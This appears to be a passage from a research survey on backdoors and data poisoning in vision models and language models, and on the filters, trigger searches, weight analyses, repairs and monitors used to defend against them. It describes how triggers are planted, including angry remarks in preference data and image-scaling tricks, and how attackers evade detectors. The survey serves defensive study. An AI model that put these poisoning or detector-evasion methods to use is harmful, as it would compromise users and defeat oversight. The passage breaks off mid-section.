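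These results also came from the larger of two limits on how much each pixel could change, and the changes were sometimes clearly visible as fine-grained noise. With the smaller limit, success on faces ranged from 0% to 98%. A smoother kind of change then raised the rate for one pair from 51.9% to 97.8% and was harder to see, so inspection by eye may catch a crude version of the attack but miss a better one. The attacker also needs to know the model's design and have access to the training data, which is more than someone who only contributes photos would normally have.

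Dao and colleagues tested several filters on one pair of volunteers. Without a filter, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time.

| Filter | Poisoned photos removed | Clean photos removed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 62.2% | 15.8% | 99.7% |
| SPECTRE | 73.0% | 19.5% | 99.7% |
| Spectral Signatures | 97.3% | 19.8% | 0% |
| SCAN | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |

The percentages fit a total of 37 poisoned photos. If that is right, SPECTRE left ten of them, enough to keep the attack at full strength, while Spectral Signatures left only one, too few for the attack to work. A filter can therefore find most of the poisoned photos and still be useless. When the model was in use, STRIP detected none of the photos with sunglasses and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the others.

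Spectral Signatures worked in this study, although it failed in the earlier face-recognition study. The poisoned photos made up a tenth of the target's folder this time instead of the majority, which is closer to the conditions the method was designed for. The two kinds of poison also differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the amount made the difference. Still, the result shows that a filter can catch poisoned training data even when the attack uses a physical trigger.

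Hiding the trigger during training also doesn't prevent accidental misidentifications. When other volunteers wore the sunglasses, the model mistook them for the target 13.9% of the time. An extra condition in the attacker's calculation reduced the rate to 2.5%.

### Triggers that appear when the image shrinks

An attacker can also hide a trigger from a human inspector by exploiting the way images are shrunk to fit a model's input size before training. One simple resizing method keeps a single pixel from each small area and discards the rest, so shrinking an 800-by-800 image to 64 by 64 keeps only 4,096 of 640,000 pixels, or 0.64%. An attacker who changes just those pixels can make the small image look quite different while the large one appears untouched.

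In *The Image Scaling Attack*, Reif, Stolz and colleagues tested this on German traffic signs. In one version, a yellow shape appeared on the shrunken signs, and the attacker labelled them all as 100 km/h signs. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the model gave that label to 99.0% of triggered test images. A clean model gave it to only 3.3%, about the share of real 100 km/h signs in the test set. Both models were 97.1% accurate on clean images.

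A label check would catch that version. In a second version, the attacker hid a green rectangle in images of the target sign and left the labels correct.

| Share of target-class images poisoned | Triggered images given the target label |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.3% |
| 5% | 22.9% |
| 10% | 79.3% |
| 30% | 93.5% |
| 50% | 99.8% |

Poisoning 30% of the target class altered only about 1% of all training images. In this version of the attack, inspecting the full-size images and their labels would not reveal anything wrong.

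The researchers also put real stickers on signs. They report that a yellow sticker reliably caused the planted error across different lighting, angles and distances, while pink and green stickers had no effect on that model. The green trigger was harder to reproduce because the sticker had to match the trained shade and position closely. They give no success rate for either sticker, so the evidence for the physical attack is much weaker than the evidence for the digital one.

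A defender can look for traces of the hidden pixels by analysing how often an image's brightness changes from one pixel to the next. This works well on the attacked images, but Reif and colleagues found similar irregularities in harmless images that had already been shrunk. The trigger is hard to see only before resizing, so a simpler check is to look at the resized images that the model receives. The attacker also needs to know the resizing method, so changing it could disrupt the hidden pattern.

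### Looking for detections that are too stable

Someone who uses a model through an online service cannot see its training data or weights, so they can only check images as they arrive. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed such a check, called TRACE, in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*. It is based on the observation that object detectors use an object's surroundings to recognise it. In the COCO dataset, for example, about 90% of balls appear on sports fields, according to the paper's supplementary material. An unfamiliar background therefore often changes a detector's confidence in an ordinary object, but has much less effect on its confidence in a false object that a trigger creates.

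TRACE first blends the image faintly with several unrelated backgrounds and measures how much the detector's confidence in each detected object varies. Very low variation is suspicious. This test can reveal a false object but not a missing one, because an object the detector doesn't report has no confidence score.

TRACE looks for triggers that make objects disappear by placing small pictures of a stop sign at different points in the image. Detectors normally recognise a stop sign almost anywhere. If a detector's confidence drops sharply when the sign is near one spot and recovers when the sign covers it, there may be a trigger underneath. TRACE combines the two measurements into one score.

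The table gives results for the object detector YOLOv5 on COCO. The F1 score combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect filter. AUROC is the probability that the filter rates a random image with a trigger as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Effect of the backdoor | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A false object appears | 0.937 | 0.913 |
| An object near the trigger changes class | 0.922 | 0.932 |
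| Every object changes class | 0.845 | 0.924 |
| An object near the trigger disappears | 0.865 | 0.880 |
| An object disappears when two ordinary objects occur together | 0.798 | 0.817 |

Averaged over seven attacks, TRACE's F1 score on this detector was 0.877, compared with 0.665 for Detector Cleanse, an earlier method designed for object detectors. TRACE performed worst when the trigger was a combination of ordinary objects, such as a person and an umbrella, which was the trigger in this test most like a natural physical one. The other triggers were mostly patterns pasted into stored images, and none of the tests used filmed objects.

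Without a correction, TRACE would also treat some harmless objects, such as ordinary stop signs, as suspicious. Stop signs have a uniform shape and colour, so detectors recognise them confidently against almost any background, just as they respond to a trigger. TRACE therefore compares each object whose detection is unusually stable with a reference picture of its reported class, and ignores the object if the two look alike. This removes many false alarms, but it needs a suitable reference picture for every class.

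An attacker who knows about TRACE can also train a backdoor to avoid it. In the test with false objects, this reduced TRACE's F1 score from 0.937 to 0.581 and its AUROC to 0.620. It also lowered the attack's success rate from 97.5% to 73.3%. Zhang and colleagues present the lower success rate as evidence that TRACE resists such attacks, but many attackers would accept it if the filter were barely better than guessing.

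Speed is another limitation. The recommended settings use 30 backgrounds and 50 rounds of stop signs, or about 80 extra runs of the detector per image. Faster R-CNN took 77 milliseconds per run in the basketball study, and at that rate 80 consecutive runs would take about six seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h would cover about 85 metres in that time.

### Newer defences and real photographs

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes a filter called TRIM, which is designed to remove the trigger from an incoming image. TRIM divides the image into regions, repaints them one at a time, and reruns the classifier after each change. If repainting a region changes the prediction, TRIM flags that region as a possible trigger. It then repaints all flagged regions and uses the classifier's prediction for the cleaned image.

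On CIFAR-10, TRIM reduced the average success rate of five attacks from 97.9% to 3.8%. Clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.8%, a considerable loss because the filter would process every image. TRIM also reduced the success rate of VSSC, which uses image generators to add objects such as flowers, from 91.6% to 5.1%, suggesting that it can remove realistic objects as well as pixel patches. But the attack listed as "Physical" used simulated patches, not photographs of real objects.

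TRIM ignores regions that cover more than a quarter of the image, because they probably contain the main subject. It could therefore miss a trigger T-shirt filmed from close up. TRIM might also remove small details that are essential to a correct answer. For example, repainting the digits on a speed limit sign should change the classifier's answer even if the sign has no trigger. TRIM's most realistic repainting method takes nearly six seconds per use on a fast graphics card, although a cruder method takes 0.02 seconds.

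Another approach avoids having to recognise the trigger. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, run a detector on clean images and count the classes of its candidate boxes before it deletes duplicates. They found that these counts roughly match how often each class appeared in the training data, unless the detector has a backdoor. Their method, DistScan, measures the mismatch as

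$$D=\tfrac12\sum_c p_c\log\frac{p_c}{m_c}+\tfrac12\sum_c q_c\log\frac{q_c}{m_c},\qquad m_c=\frac{p_c+q_c}{2}$$

where p_c is the share of candidate boxes with class c and q_c is that class's share of the training objects. D is zero when the two sets of shares are identical, and DistScan flags the model if D is too high.

DistScan classified 97.0% of 288 detectors correctly on average, 27 percentage points better than the best alternative. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on those same detectors, so the figure is probably somewhat optimistic. They also tested only attacks that affect the whole scene, and kept only backdoored detectors that almost completely failed when the trigger appeared. A backdoor that changes the label of one stop sign might shift the class counts much less. A malicious publisher who supplies the training statistics could also alter them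 to match the model.

A few defences deal specifically with real objects. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025; first presented in 2021) describes a method for working out which accessory, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, activates a backdoor. The correct accessory was among the method's five best guesses 74% of the time, compared with 56% for trying many accessories. This narrows the search, but a defender would still have to test the five candidates, and about a quarter of the time the trigger would not be among them.

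*SecureGaze* (2025) includes a test of a model that estimates where a person is looking. The trigger was a piece of white tape, which people wore on their faces in front of a camera, and it made the model's estimates wrong. The researchers repaired the model instead of filtering its inputs. Afterwards, its estimates for people with the tape overlapped with those for people without it, and matched the four corners of the screen where the target had appeared. This is direct evidence that a defence can work against a real object, although the test covered only one kind of trigger and one task.

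## Why trigger phrases are hard to filter

The hard part of filtering out a trigger phrase is learning what the phrase is. A defender can look for it in the training text, in the trained model and in the prompts the model receives in use. Once the defender knows the phrase, a computer can find and delete every exact copy, which is much easier than finding an object in photos.

| Where the defender looks | What the defender can see | What the defender must guess |
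|---|---|---|
| Training text | Every document or example | Which ones are poisoned and what they have in common |
| Finished model | The weights, and the model's answer to any prompt | The trigger, and often the planted behaviour |
| Live prompts | The prompt, the answer and perhaps the model's internal activity | Whether something in the prompt changed the answer |

Few defenders can look in all three places. Someone who downloads a model usually has no access to its training text, and a customer of an online service sees only prompts and answers.

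### Odd words in the training text

A rare trigger token such as "cf" makes a text less predictable to a language model, so the text's perplexity can reveal it. For a text of N words, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{p_i}\Big)^{1/N}$$

where p_i is the probability the model gives to word i after reading the words before it. ONION, a filter from 2021, deletes each word in turn and recalculates the perplexity. If the perplexity falls sharply without a particular word, ONION removes that word as a possible trigger.

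Suppose a film review has ten words, each with a probability of 1 in 40, so its perplexity is 40. Inserting "cf", with a probability of one in a million, raises the perplexity to about 100. Deleting "cf" brings it back to 40, and no other deletion has nearly as large an effect. A filter that looks for such a drop would miss the trigger sentence "I watched this 3D movie", because its words fit together and fit a film review. Deleting one of them changes little and may even make the sentence less fluent.

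In a 1,000-word document, adding the trigger "cf" would raise the perplexity only from 40 to 40.4. A perplexity filter therefore has to examine short passages, and it will flag many harmless ones, since product codes, foreign names and typing errors are unpredictable too.

Afane, Satyam and colleagues report in *SCOUT* that existing defences work against trigger words that are out of context but fail against words that suit the subject. Searching for the trigger doesn't reveal concealed poisoning, such as the James Bond attack on film reviews, but some of the poisoned sentences are nonsense and might have a high enough perplexity to be detected.

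### A few hundred documents in a billion

Suppose a developer has a billion documents and 250 of them are poisoned, which can be enough to plant a simple backdoor. A filter that catches 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones would flag 225 poisoned documents and about 10 million clean ones, so only about one flagged document in 44,000 would be poisoned. Reading all the flagged documents at ten seconds each would take one person about 14 years of full-time work. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the filter could wrongly flag only about one clean document in 4.4 million.

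But the developer could delete everything the filter flags without knowing which documents are poisoned. This would remove 1% of the training text and leave 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The attacker could respond by adding 2,500 documents, so that 250 survive. Deletion also works only if the filter catches most of the poisoned documents. If fluent poisoned documents pass as easily as clean ones, the filter removes only two or three of the original 250.

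More complicated backdoors may be easier to find. Hu and colleagues used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents to make an agent write a particular command. If the billion documents contained that many, about one in 23 of the flagged documents would be poisoned, and a reader would soon notice the repeated command.

### Anger as a trigger

Developers also train language models on preference data, in which people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The model learns to give answers like the preferred ones. These datasets are much smaller than the pretraining text, so they are more practical to check, but the trigger may have no fixed wording to search for.

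In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that makes a model comply with violent requests when the user sounds angry. The attacker can change a small share of the preference data but cannot control the training. Each poisoned example combines a violent request with an angry remark and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The researchers generated more than 5,000 angry remarks, on subjects from sport to family disputes, and used a varied selection as triggers.

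They compared this attack with one that uses the fixed word "SUDO". The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Normal prompts | Triggers used in training | New angry remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "SUDO" | 1% | 23.5% | 71.0% | 47.8% |
| 100 angry remarks | 1% | 23.7% | 69.3% | 71.7% |
| "SUDO" | 10% | 28.0% | 87.4% | 51.2% |
| 2,000 angry remarks | 10% | 28.1% | 86.1% | 85.6% |

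New angry remarks worked about as well as those in the training data, so filtering out the known ones would not protect the model. The emotional backdoor accounts for only part of the 85.6%. The model trained on "SUDO" had not learned to connect anger with harmful answers, yet it gave harmful answers to about half of the angry requests. By that rough comparison, the backdoor adds about 34 percentage points, though the true effect could be larger because the "SUDO" poisoning may itself have weakened that model's refusals.

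The angry remarks increased perplexity by 2.7%, compared with 59% for "SUDO". Each remark appeared only two to four times in the poisoned data, so counting repeated phrases would not do much to expose them either.

Dutta and colleagues tested six defences on a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B. Without a defence, new angry remarks produced harmful answers 75.8% of the time. ONION, which deletes odd words, reduced this only to 70.5%, because an angry remark is still angry without them. Four others, including Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering, left the rate between 72.3% and 75.2%. Merging the model's weights with those of other models worked best, reducing it to 53.2%. Dutta and colleagues call this defence only marginally effective, which seems too harsh for a drop of more than 22 points, although most attacks still succeeded.

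The researchers also asked a language model, GPT-5.2, to look for poisoned examples. It found more, with fewer false alarms, when they told it the triggers were emotional, and did even better when they described the wording.

A defender could also examine the answers instead of the prompts. Every poisoned example marks the more harmful of two answers as better, so a second model could look for such choices without any information about anger. Honest annotators also make mistakes, so this check might miss a poisoning rate of 1%, but a rate of 10% should be hard to overlook.

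### Searching for the trigger in a finished model

Without the training data, a defender can search for text that makes the model misbehave. This is called trigger inversion. Neural Cleanse does the same for images by searching for a small patch. For text, the search looks for the string t that maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(b\mid x_i,t)$$

where b is the suspected behaviour, such as complying with a harmful request, and x_1 to x_n are test prompts to which the defender adds t.

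A search for an image patch can improve the patch gradually by making pixels slightly lighter or darker. Text doesn't allow such small steps, because there is no token halfway between "cf" and "here". A calculation on the model's weights can suggest promising replacement tokens, but the search still has to test them. Trying every possibility is practical only for very short triggers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 1,000 tests per second, checking every one-token trigger takes 50 seconds, while checking every three-token trigger takes about 4,000 years.

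The search can also return words that produce the suspected behaviour in a model without a backdoor. If a company suspects that a model has been poisoned to write negatively about its cars, the search may find "recall" or "lawsuit". If the suspected behaviour is complying with harmful requests, the search may find a jailbreak, which is text that gets past a model's safety training without needing a backdoor.

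According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searches of this kind achieved a recall of about 16% in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition. Randomly chosen sentences did roughly as well.

### ToxScreen and five kinds of trigger

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, trained about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights to test whether a defender could recover the triggers. They assumed the defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model.

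Three search methods that use the model's gradients found general jailbreaks but never recovered a planted trigger. A simpler method added each of about 24,000 random tokens to around 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the suspected behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

However, the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list themselves. The test therefore shows how well the method recognises a trigger already on the list, but a real defender's list might not include the trigger.

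| Kind of trigger | Example | Problem for a search through single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | "pls" | A full list of the vocabulary would contain it |
| Several tokens | "the year is 2027" | The list contains the phrase only if someone adds it |
| Semantic | Expressions for Joe Biden | Related names also activate the backdoor |
| Style | Generation Z slang | No single word is the trigger |
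| Person under discussion | Elon Musk | The defender must already suspect that person |

The method's results for "pls" were most convincing when few other tokens had the same effect. On one safety classifier, "pls" ranked first, but 97% of random tokens also made the model classify harmful prompts as safe, so the ranking was uninformative. The trigger ranked 23rd on another classifier and 345th in a test of refusals in a 4-billion-parameter model.

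The semantic trigger was easier to notice but harder to identify exactly. Hughes and colleagues trained the model on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then tested it with "Joe Biden", which had not appeared in training. Phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. A defender could discover that mentions of prominent US politicians changed the model's behaviour without learning which politician the attacker had chosen.

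To distinguish triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers measured how strongly the model's refusal signal depended on its input and weights together. Planted triggers usually reduced this measure to 80% of its normal value or less, while most jailbreaks did not. The paper gives a cutoff of 70% when describing the method but uses 80% in its results, so the check needs testing on new models with a cutoff fixed in advance.

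Backdoored models also scored up to 10% differently from clean ones on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models answer truthfully. A defender in this scenario can't make that comparison because they don't have a clean model trained on the same data.

### Getting the model to reproduce its poisoned data

Language models memorise parts of their training text, so a poisoned model may reproduce some of its poisoned examples. Microsoft's "Trigger in the Haystack" scanner (2026) uses these examples to find triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how the scanner extracts them, looks for recurring strings, and ranks those strings by their effect on the model's output and attention. Attention determines how much each earlier token influences the next one, and triggers tend to receive a lot of it.

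The scanner needs the model's weights and the ability to run it, but the defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that the best earlier method of this kind, apparently Microsoft's, detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged no clean ones. In six models with a backdoor that inserted insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all cases.

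These results are much better than those of earlier searches, but the method is designed mainly for fixed triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the method's central assumption on a model whose backdoor is activated by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one had anything to do with the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have activated the backdoor because it isn't obsessive.

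A model without a backdoor might also mention Harry Potter once in 512 texts, so the sample contained almost no useful evidence. The researchers didn't run Microsoft's whole scanner, which tries many ways of generating text. Still, if a trigger has no fixed wording, the scanner may have no recurring string to find.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

A finding from November 2026 makes it possible to look for a trigger without running the suspect model at all. The defender compares the fine-tuned model with the original model it came from. If ΔW is the change that fine-tuning made to a set of weights, and x_k is the internal signal that token k produces in the original model, the token's score is

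$$\sigma(k)=\lVert\Delta W\,x_k\rVert,\qquad z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

The first formula measures how much fine-tuning changed the model's response to the token. The second compares that change with its average μ and standard deviation s across clean fine-tuned versions of the same model. The comparison is needed because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly whatever the task. In three cases tested both ways, the method found the trigger in all three with the comparison and in none without it.

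The trigger "Quartz ledger:" makes a model agree with a user's wrong answer. For this trigger, the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. A defender who knows one word of the phrase can try likely completions.

An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. The method recovered none of 16 triggers when the attacker kept the backdoor out of the layers that the method reads and filled those layers with harmless-looking changes. It also failed on all eight models trained with a penalty on the trigger's score. Those backdoors still worked every time, and clean accuracy didn't change.

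Even with the penalty, the trigger ranked first in at least one of the places the method examined in each of the eight models. It no longer ranked first when the method combined the rankings. The method would have found the trigger if it had reported about ten candidates instead of one, though perhaps with more false alarms on clean models.

The method's strongest results come from models with fewer than 0.5 billion weights, all trained on one artificial task. Another detector that uses only weights did well on models with 1.5 billion weights but was only slightly better than guessing at 7 billion. The method can also give a high score to a trigger that no longer works. In one model, it ranked the trigger first even though later training had accidentally destroyed the backdoor.

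*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model to fit it to a task. The method detects whether an adapter is poisoned but doesn't identify the trigger, and it must be calibrated on hundreds of clean and poisoned adapters.

The methods that try to name a trigger need different kinds of access.

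| Method | Must run the suspect model | Must know the planted behaviour | Needs clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token ranking in *ToxScreen* | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft's scanner | Yes | No | No |
| Reading fine-tuning weights | No | No | The original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions |

A customer who can only send prompts to an online service could use only the token ranking, which requires only the model's answers. Testing each of 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts would take about 3.6 million requests. The customer couldn't run the researchers' check for telling triggers from jailbreaks, because it requires the model's weights.

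### Disabling a trigger without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without learning its trigger. Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"), a November report on the Russian site SecurityLab, describes three ways of doing this. One removes suspicious directions from an adapter's weights. Another directs the malicious behaviour into a separate part of the model during training, so that the developer can switch that part off. Antipov reports that both of these methods reduced attack success from around 100% to 10% or less in most tests.

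The remaining method comes from Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, a paper presented at the AI conference ICLR. It is for defenders who know neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour and have no clean copy of the model. Li and Kim make six pairs of copies of the suspect model. They train one copy in each pair on clean data, and the other on the same data plus a new backdoor of their own. The difference between the two copies is

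$$\Delta_i=\theta_i^{\text{poisoned}}-\theta_i^{\text{clean}}$$

Any backdoor already in the suspect model is in both copies, so it largely cancels out. Li and Kim look for parts of the model that change strongly and in the same direction across all six pairs, on the theory that different backdoors rely on the same parts. They reset those parts in the suspect model, then retrain it briefly on 200 clean examples.

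The table shows average success rates for five attacks on two sizes of Llama 2. The backdoors made the model either refuse harmless requests or change the tone of its answers.

| Planted behaviour | Model size (weights) | No defence | Clean retraining only | Li and Kim's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 7 billion | 82.0% | 82.7% | 6.7% |
| Refusal | 13 billion | 84.8% | 87.8% | 26.5% |
| Change of tone | 7 billion | 28.2% | 30.0% | 2.1% |
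| Change of tone | 13 billion | 52.4% | 52.2% | 3.2% |

Clean retraining alone had no effect, so the effect came from resetting the suspicious parts. More than a quarter of the refusal attacks on the larger model still succeeded. That rate was 12.9% when Li and Kim changed only an adapter instead of the full model.

Some conditions of the test may have favoured the method. In the paper's illustration, the attacker's trigger is "BadMagic" and produces an insult, and the practice backdoors use words like "PurpleWolf" to produce similar insults. A backdoor triggered by anger or a topic might rely on different parts of the model. Li and Kim reset 3% of the relevant parts in the smaller model and 8% in the larger one. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have to choose this share without being able to measure attack success.

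The repair only partly restored the model. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, a clean version of the smaller model scored 6.27, one poisoned version 3.52 and the repaired version 5.68. The poisoned model's score was low enough that an owner might well have noticed a problem before looking for a backdoor.

Other repair methods need more information. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) can construct a repair for an adapter within 20 seconds, but it needs a trustworthy copy of the model that the adapter modifies. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a method that requires the trigger itself, so a defender would have to recover the phrase first.

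### Rewording live prompts

If a backdoor is still in the model, the last chance to stop it is when someone uses the trigger. A second language model could reword each prompt before it reaches the suspect model. For example, it might change "Quartz ledger: What is the capital of Peru?" to "Which city is Peru's capital?", removing the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger".

A filter that rewords prompts has to keep some triggers because the user's request depends on them. An agent can't open a file if the filter changes its path, and a question about a James Bond film has to name the film. Rewording can remove the angry tone from a complaint, but the tone may matter to the answer. *GREAT* found that new angry remarks were as effective as those used in training, which suggests that the backdoor will often work if the tone stays.

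A backdoor trained on a fixed trigger may also respond to other wording. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained a backdoor on a reference to one RFC, a type of numbered document about internet standards, and found that a reference to any RFC activated it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute trigger words also produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Some of those words may have worked as jailbreaks, as random tokens did in *ToxScreen*. This imprecision helps defenders search for the trigger, because a near miss can reveal it, but it makes rewording prompts a less reliable defense.

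### Checking answers and internal signals

A defender can also check the answer instead of changing the prompt. *CleanGen* (2024) compares the suspect model with a second model while the answer is generated. If the suspect model gives a token a suspiciously high probability, *CleanGen* replaces it with the second model's choice. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but the second model must not have the same backdoor. Against the angry remarks in *GREAT*, *CleanGen* reduced the attack's success rate only from 75.8% to 72.3%.

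Checking the model's output for harmful content is simpler and doesn't depend on how the user phrased the request. If the model explains how to hurt someone, the filter can block the answer whether the cause was a backdoor, a jailbreak or an ordinary mistake. For an agent, a rule against running programs from unknown servers would block the command that Hu and colleagues planted. Such checks work poorly when the bad answer looks normal. A filter would need geographical data to catch a false claim that Quito is the capital of Peru, and it might miss a subtle security flaw in a long program.

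Defenders who run the model can also monitor its internal activity. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that make models switch from English to French or German, and found internal features that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. The researchers knew the triggers when they looked for these features, but a defender normally wouldn't know them.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a more practical result, in which simple classifiers detected with an AUROC above 99% that a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Some had learned from general examples that gave no information about the trigger. The paper also warns that the signal may differ in other model families, and that an attacker who knows about the classifier could train a backdoor to avoid it.

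Rare attacks cause a base-rate problem here too. If a service receives a million prompts a day and ten contain the trigger, a monitor that catches all ten but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others raises about 1,000 false alarms. That may be acceptable if an alarm only sends the prompt to a second, trusted model, but not if it blocks the user's account.

### Which premises survive

Trigger phrases are hard but not impossible to filter. Fluent triggers get past filters that look for strange words, but the poisoned examples may still be detectable if their answers are wrong or harmful, even when the prompts look ordinary. Poisoned documents are also hard to identify because they are rare, but a developer can still delete suspicious text in bulk.

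In the models that researchers have tested, defenders with access to the weights can often recover a short, fixed trigger phrase despite the large number of possible phrases, unless the attacker has prepared for the method they use. They have much less success when the trigger is a tone, a topic or a person under discussion. There may be no single phrase to find, and deleting every angry message or every mention of a politician would remove much of what people legitimately want to say.

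A defender can stop an attack without finding the trigger phrase, either with Li and Kim's repairs or by checking the model's answers, though neither method stops every attack.

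## Evidence of use outside research

Since no defence stops every attack, the practical danger depends partly on whether anyone outside research has used a backdoor. Lists of AI failures can give the wrong impression because they may include research experiments. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on such failures, includes IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017), an article about an experiment in which Eykholt and colleagues used stickers to make their own classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The classifier had no backdoor, and nobody had attacked a car in use.

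### Four conditions for a real attack

A malicious backdoor attack on a deployed system has to meet four conditions, and each needs its own evidence.

| Condition | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| The model is in actual use | People outside the research team rely on it |
| Someone planted the association | Poisoned training examples or altered weights |
| The trigger reached the model in the field | A camera recording, a log of prompts or the object itself |
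| Whoever planted it meant harm | Malicious software, a profit or private messages |

If a car failed to stop at a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it, the camera footage could show that the car's model classified the sign as a speed limit sign. To find out whether the sticker was a trigger, investigators would have to run the footage through a model without the backdoor, or find mislabelled photos of stop signs with the sticker in the training data. Even those photos would not prove intent, because a contractor might have mislabelled them through carelessness.

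The next table applies the conditions to the main cases.

| Case | In actual use | Planted | In the field | Harmful intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' road tests on their own backdoored models | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tape and stickers that fooled commercial cars | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Latin phrase in the public model Gaperon-8B | Yes | Yes | Not shown | No |
| Microsoft's edited agent model | No | Yes | No | No |
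| Trigger phrase in model files on Hugging Face | Probably | Not in the weights | Probably | Yes |
| Corrupted text published by activists | Not shown | Not shown | No trigger | Yes |
| Political terms that worsen DeepSeek-R1's code | Yes | Not shown | In tests | Not shown |

No case meets all four conditions. The number a case meets is only a rough measure, because two cases with the same count can fail for opposite reasons. The researchers who put a Post-it note on a stop sign, or tested poisoned detectors on video filmed from moving cars, had planted the backdoors themselves in models that nobody else used. Their tests show that a trigger can work on a real road, but they don't show that an outsider could get poisoned data into a manufacturer's model, which would be hard. Tests on commercial cars used models that drivers relied on, but nobody had planted a backdoor in them.

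Gaperon-8B was released with a working backdoor, but this was not an attack. Its developers themselves planted the harmless trigger, which makes the model switch languages.

### Tape and stickers on commercial cars

Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, uses road markings to recognise its lane. In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), researchers at Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, put stickers on the road that caused Autopilot to steer a car into the oncoming lane. They also steered a Model S with a wireless gamepad, even when Autopilot was off. This first required breaking into the car's software, while anyone can put stickers on a road.

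Tesla replied that the researchers had changed the physical environment around the car, for example by putting tape on the road, according to The Drive's *You Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground*. They had, but an attacker using a physical trigger would do the same. The driver's responsibility to step in when Autopilot makes a mistake, which the article also mentions, is a better reason to expect that such an error would not always end in a crash.

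A year later, Steve Povolny and Shivangee Trivedi of the security firm McAfee tested two Teslas built in 2016, a Model S and a Model X. The Register (2020) reports that they stuck about 5 centimetres of black tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign. The Model X's camera system, made by the Israeli company Mobileye, read the sign as 85 mph, and the car began to speed up. The tape went across the middle of the first digit, according to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*. A longer middle bar makes a 3 look more like an 8, so a person might also misread the digit at a glance. However, a driver would probably find an 85 mph limit suspicious on that road.

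The tape did not fool newer Teslas, which no longer used Mobileye's cameras. ITPro's *McAfee researchers trick Tesla autopilot with a strip of tape* cites Mobileye's figure of more than 40 million vehicles with its technology. Those vehicles had different cameras and software, so the tape may not fool all of them. But the figure shows how far an error or a planted backdoor could spread if many manufacturers bought the same model from one supplier.

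Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above* describes another test, in which a security group in Israel used a drone to project a speed limit sign onto a building. A Mobileye unit in a passing Renault then changed the limit it reported to the driver from 30 to 90 km/h. The unit only provides information and cannot accelerate the car. It read the projected number correctly but mistook the projection for a real sign.

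These tests are not evidence of backdoors, because the researchers had no part in training the cars' models and nothing suggests that anyone had taught those models to respond to tape or stickers. The tests do show what can happen after a camera system makes a mistake. The Model X acted on an implausible speed limit and no other system stopped it, and it might have done the same if a backdoor had caused the misreading. IEEE Spectrum suggests that cars check camera readings against a record of sign locations, which could catch a false reading whether it came from tape, a projector or a backdoor trigger.

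### A trigger phrase in downloaded model files

In November 2026, a security researcher found a trigger phrase in models that someone had published to attack anyone who used them. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model. Five repositories, from two accounts, were malicious.

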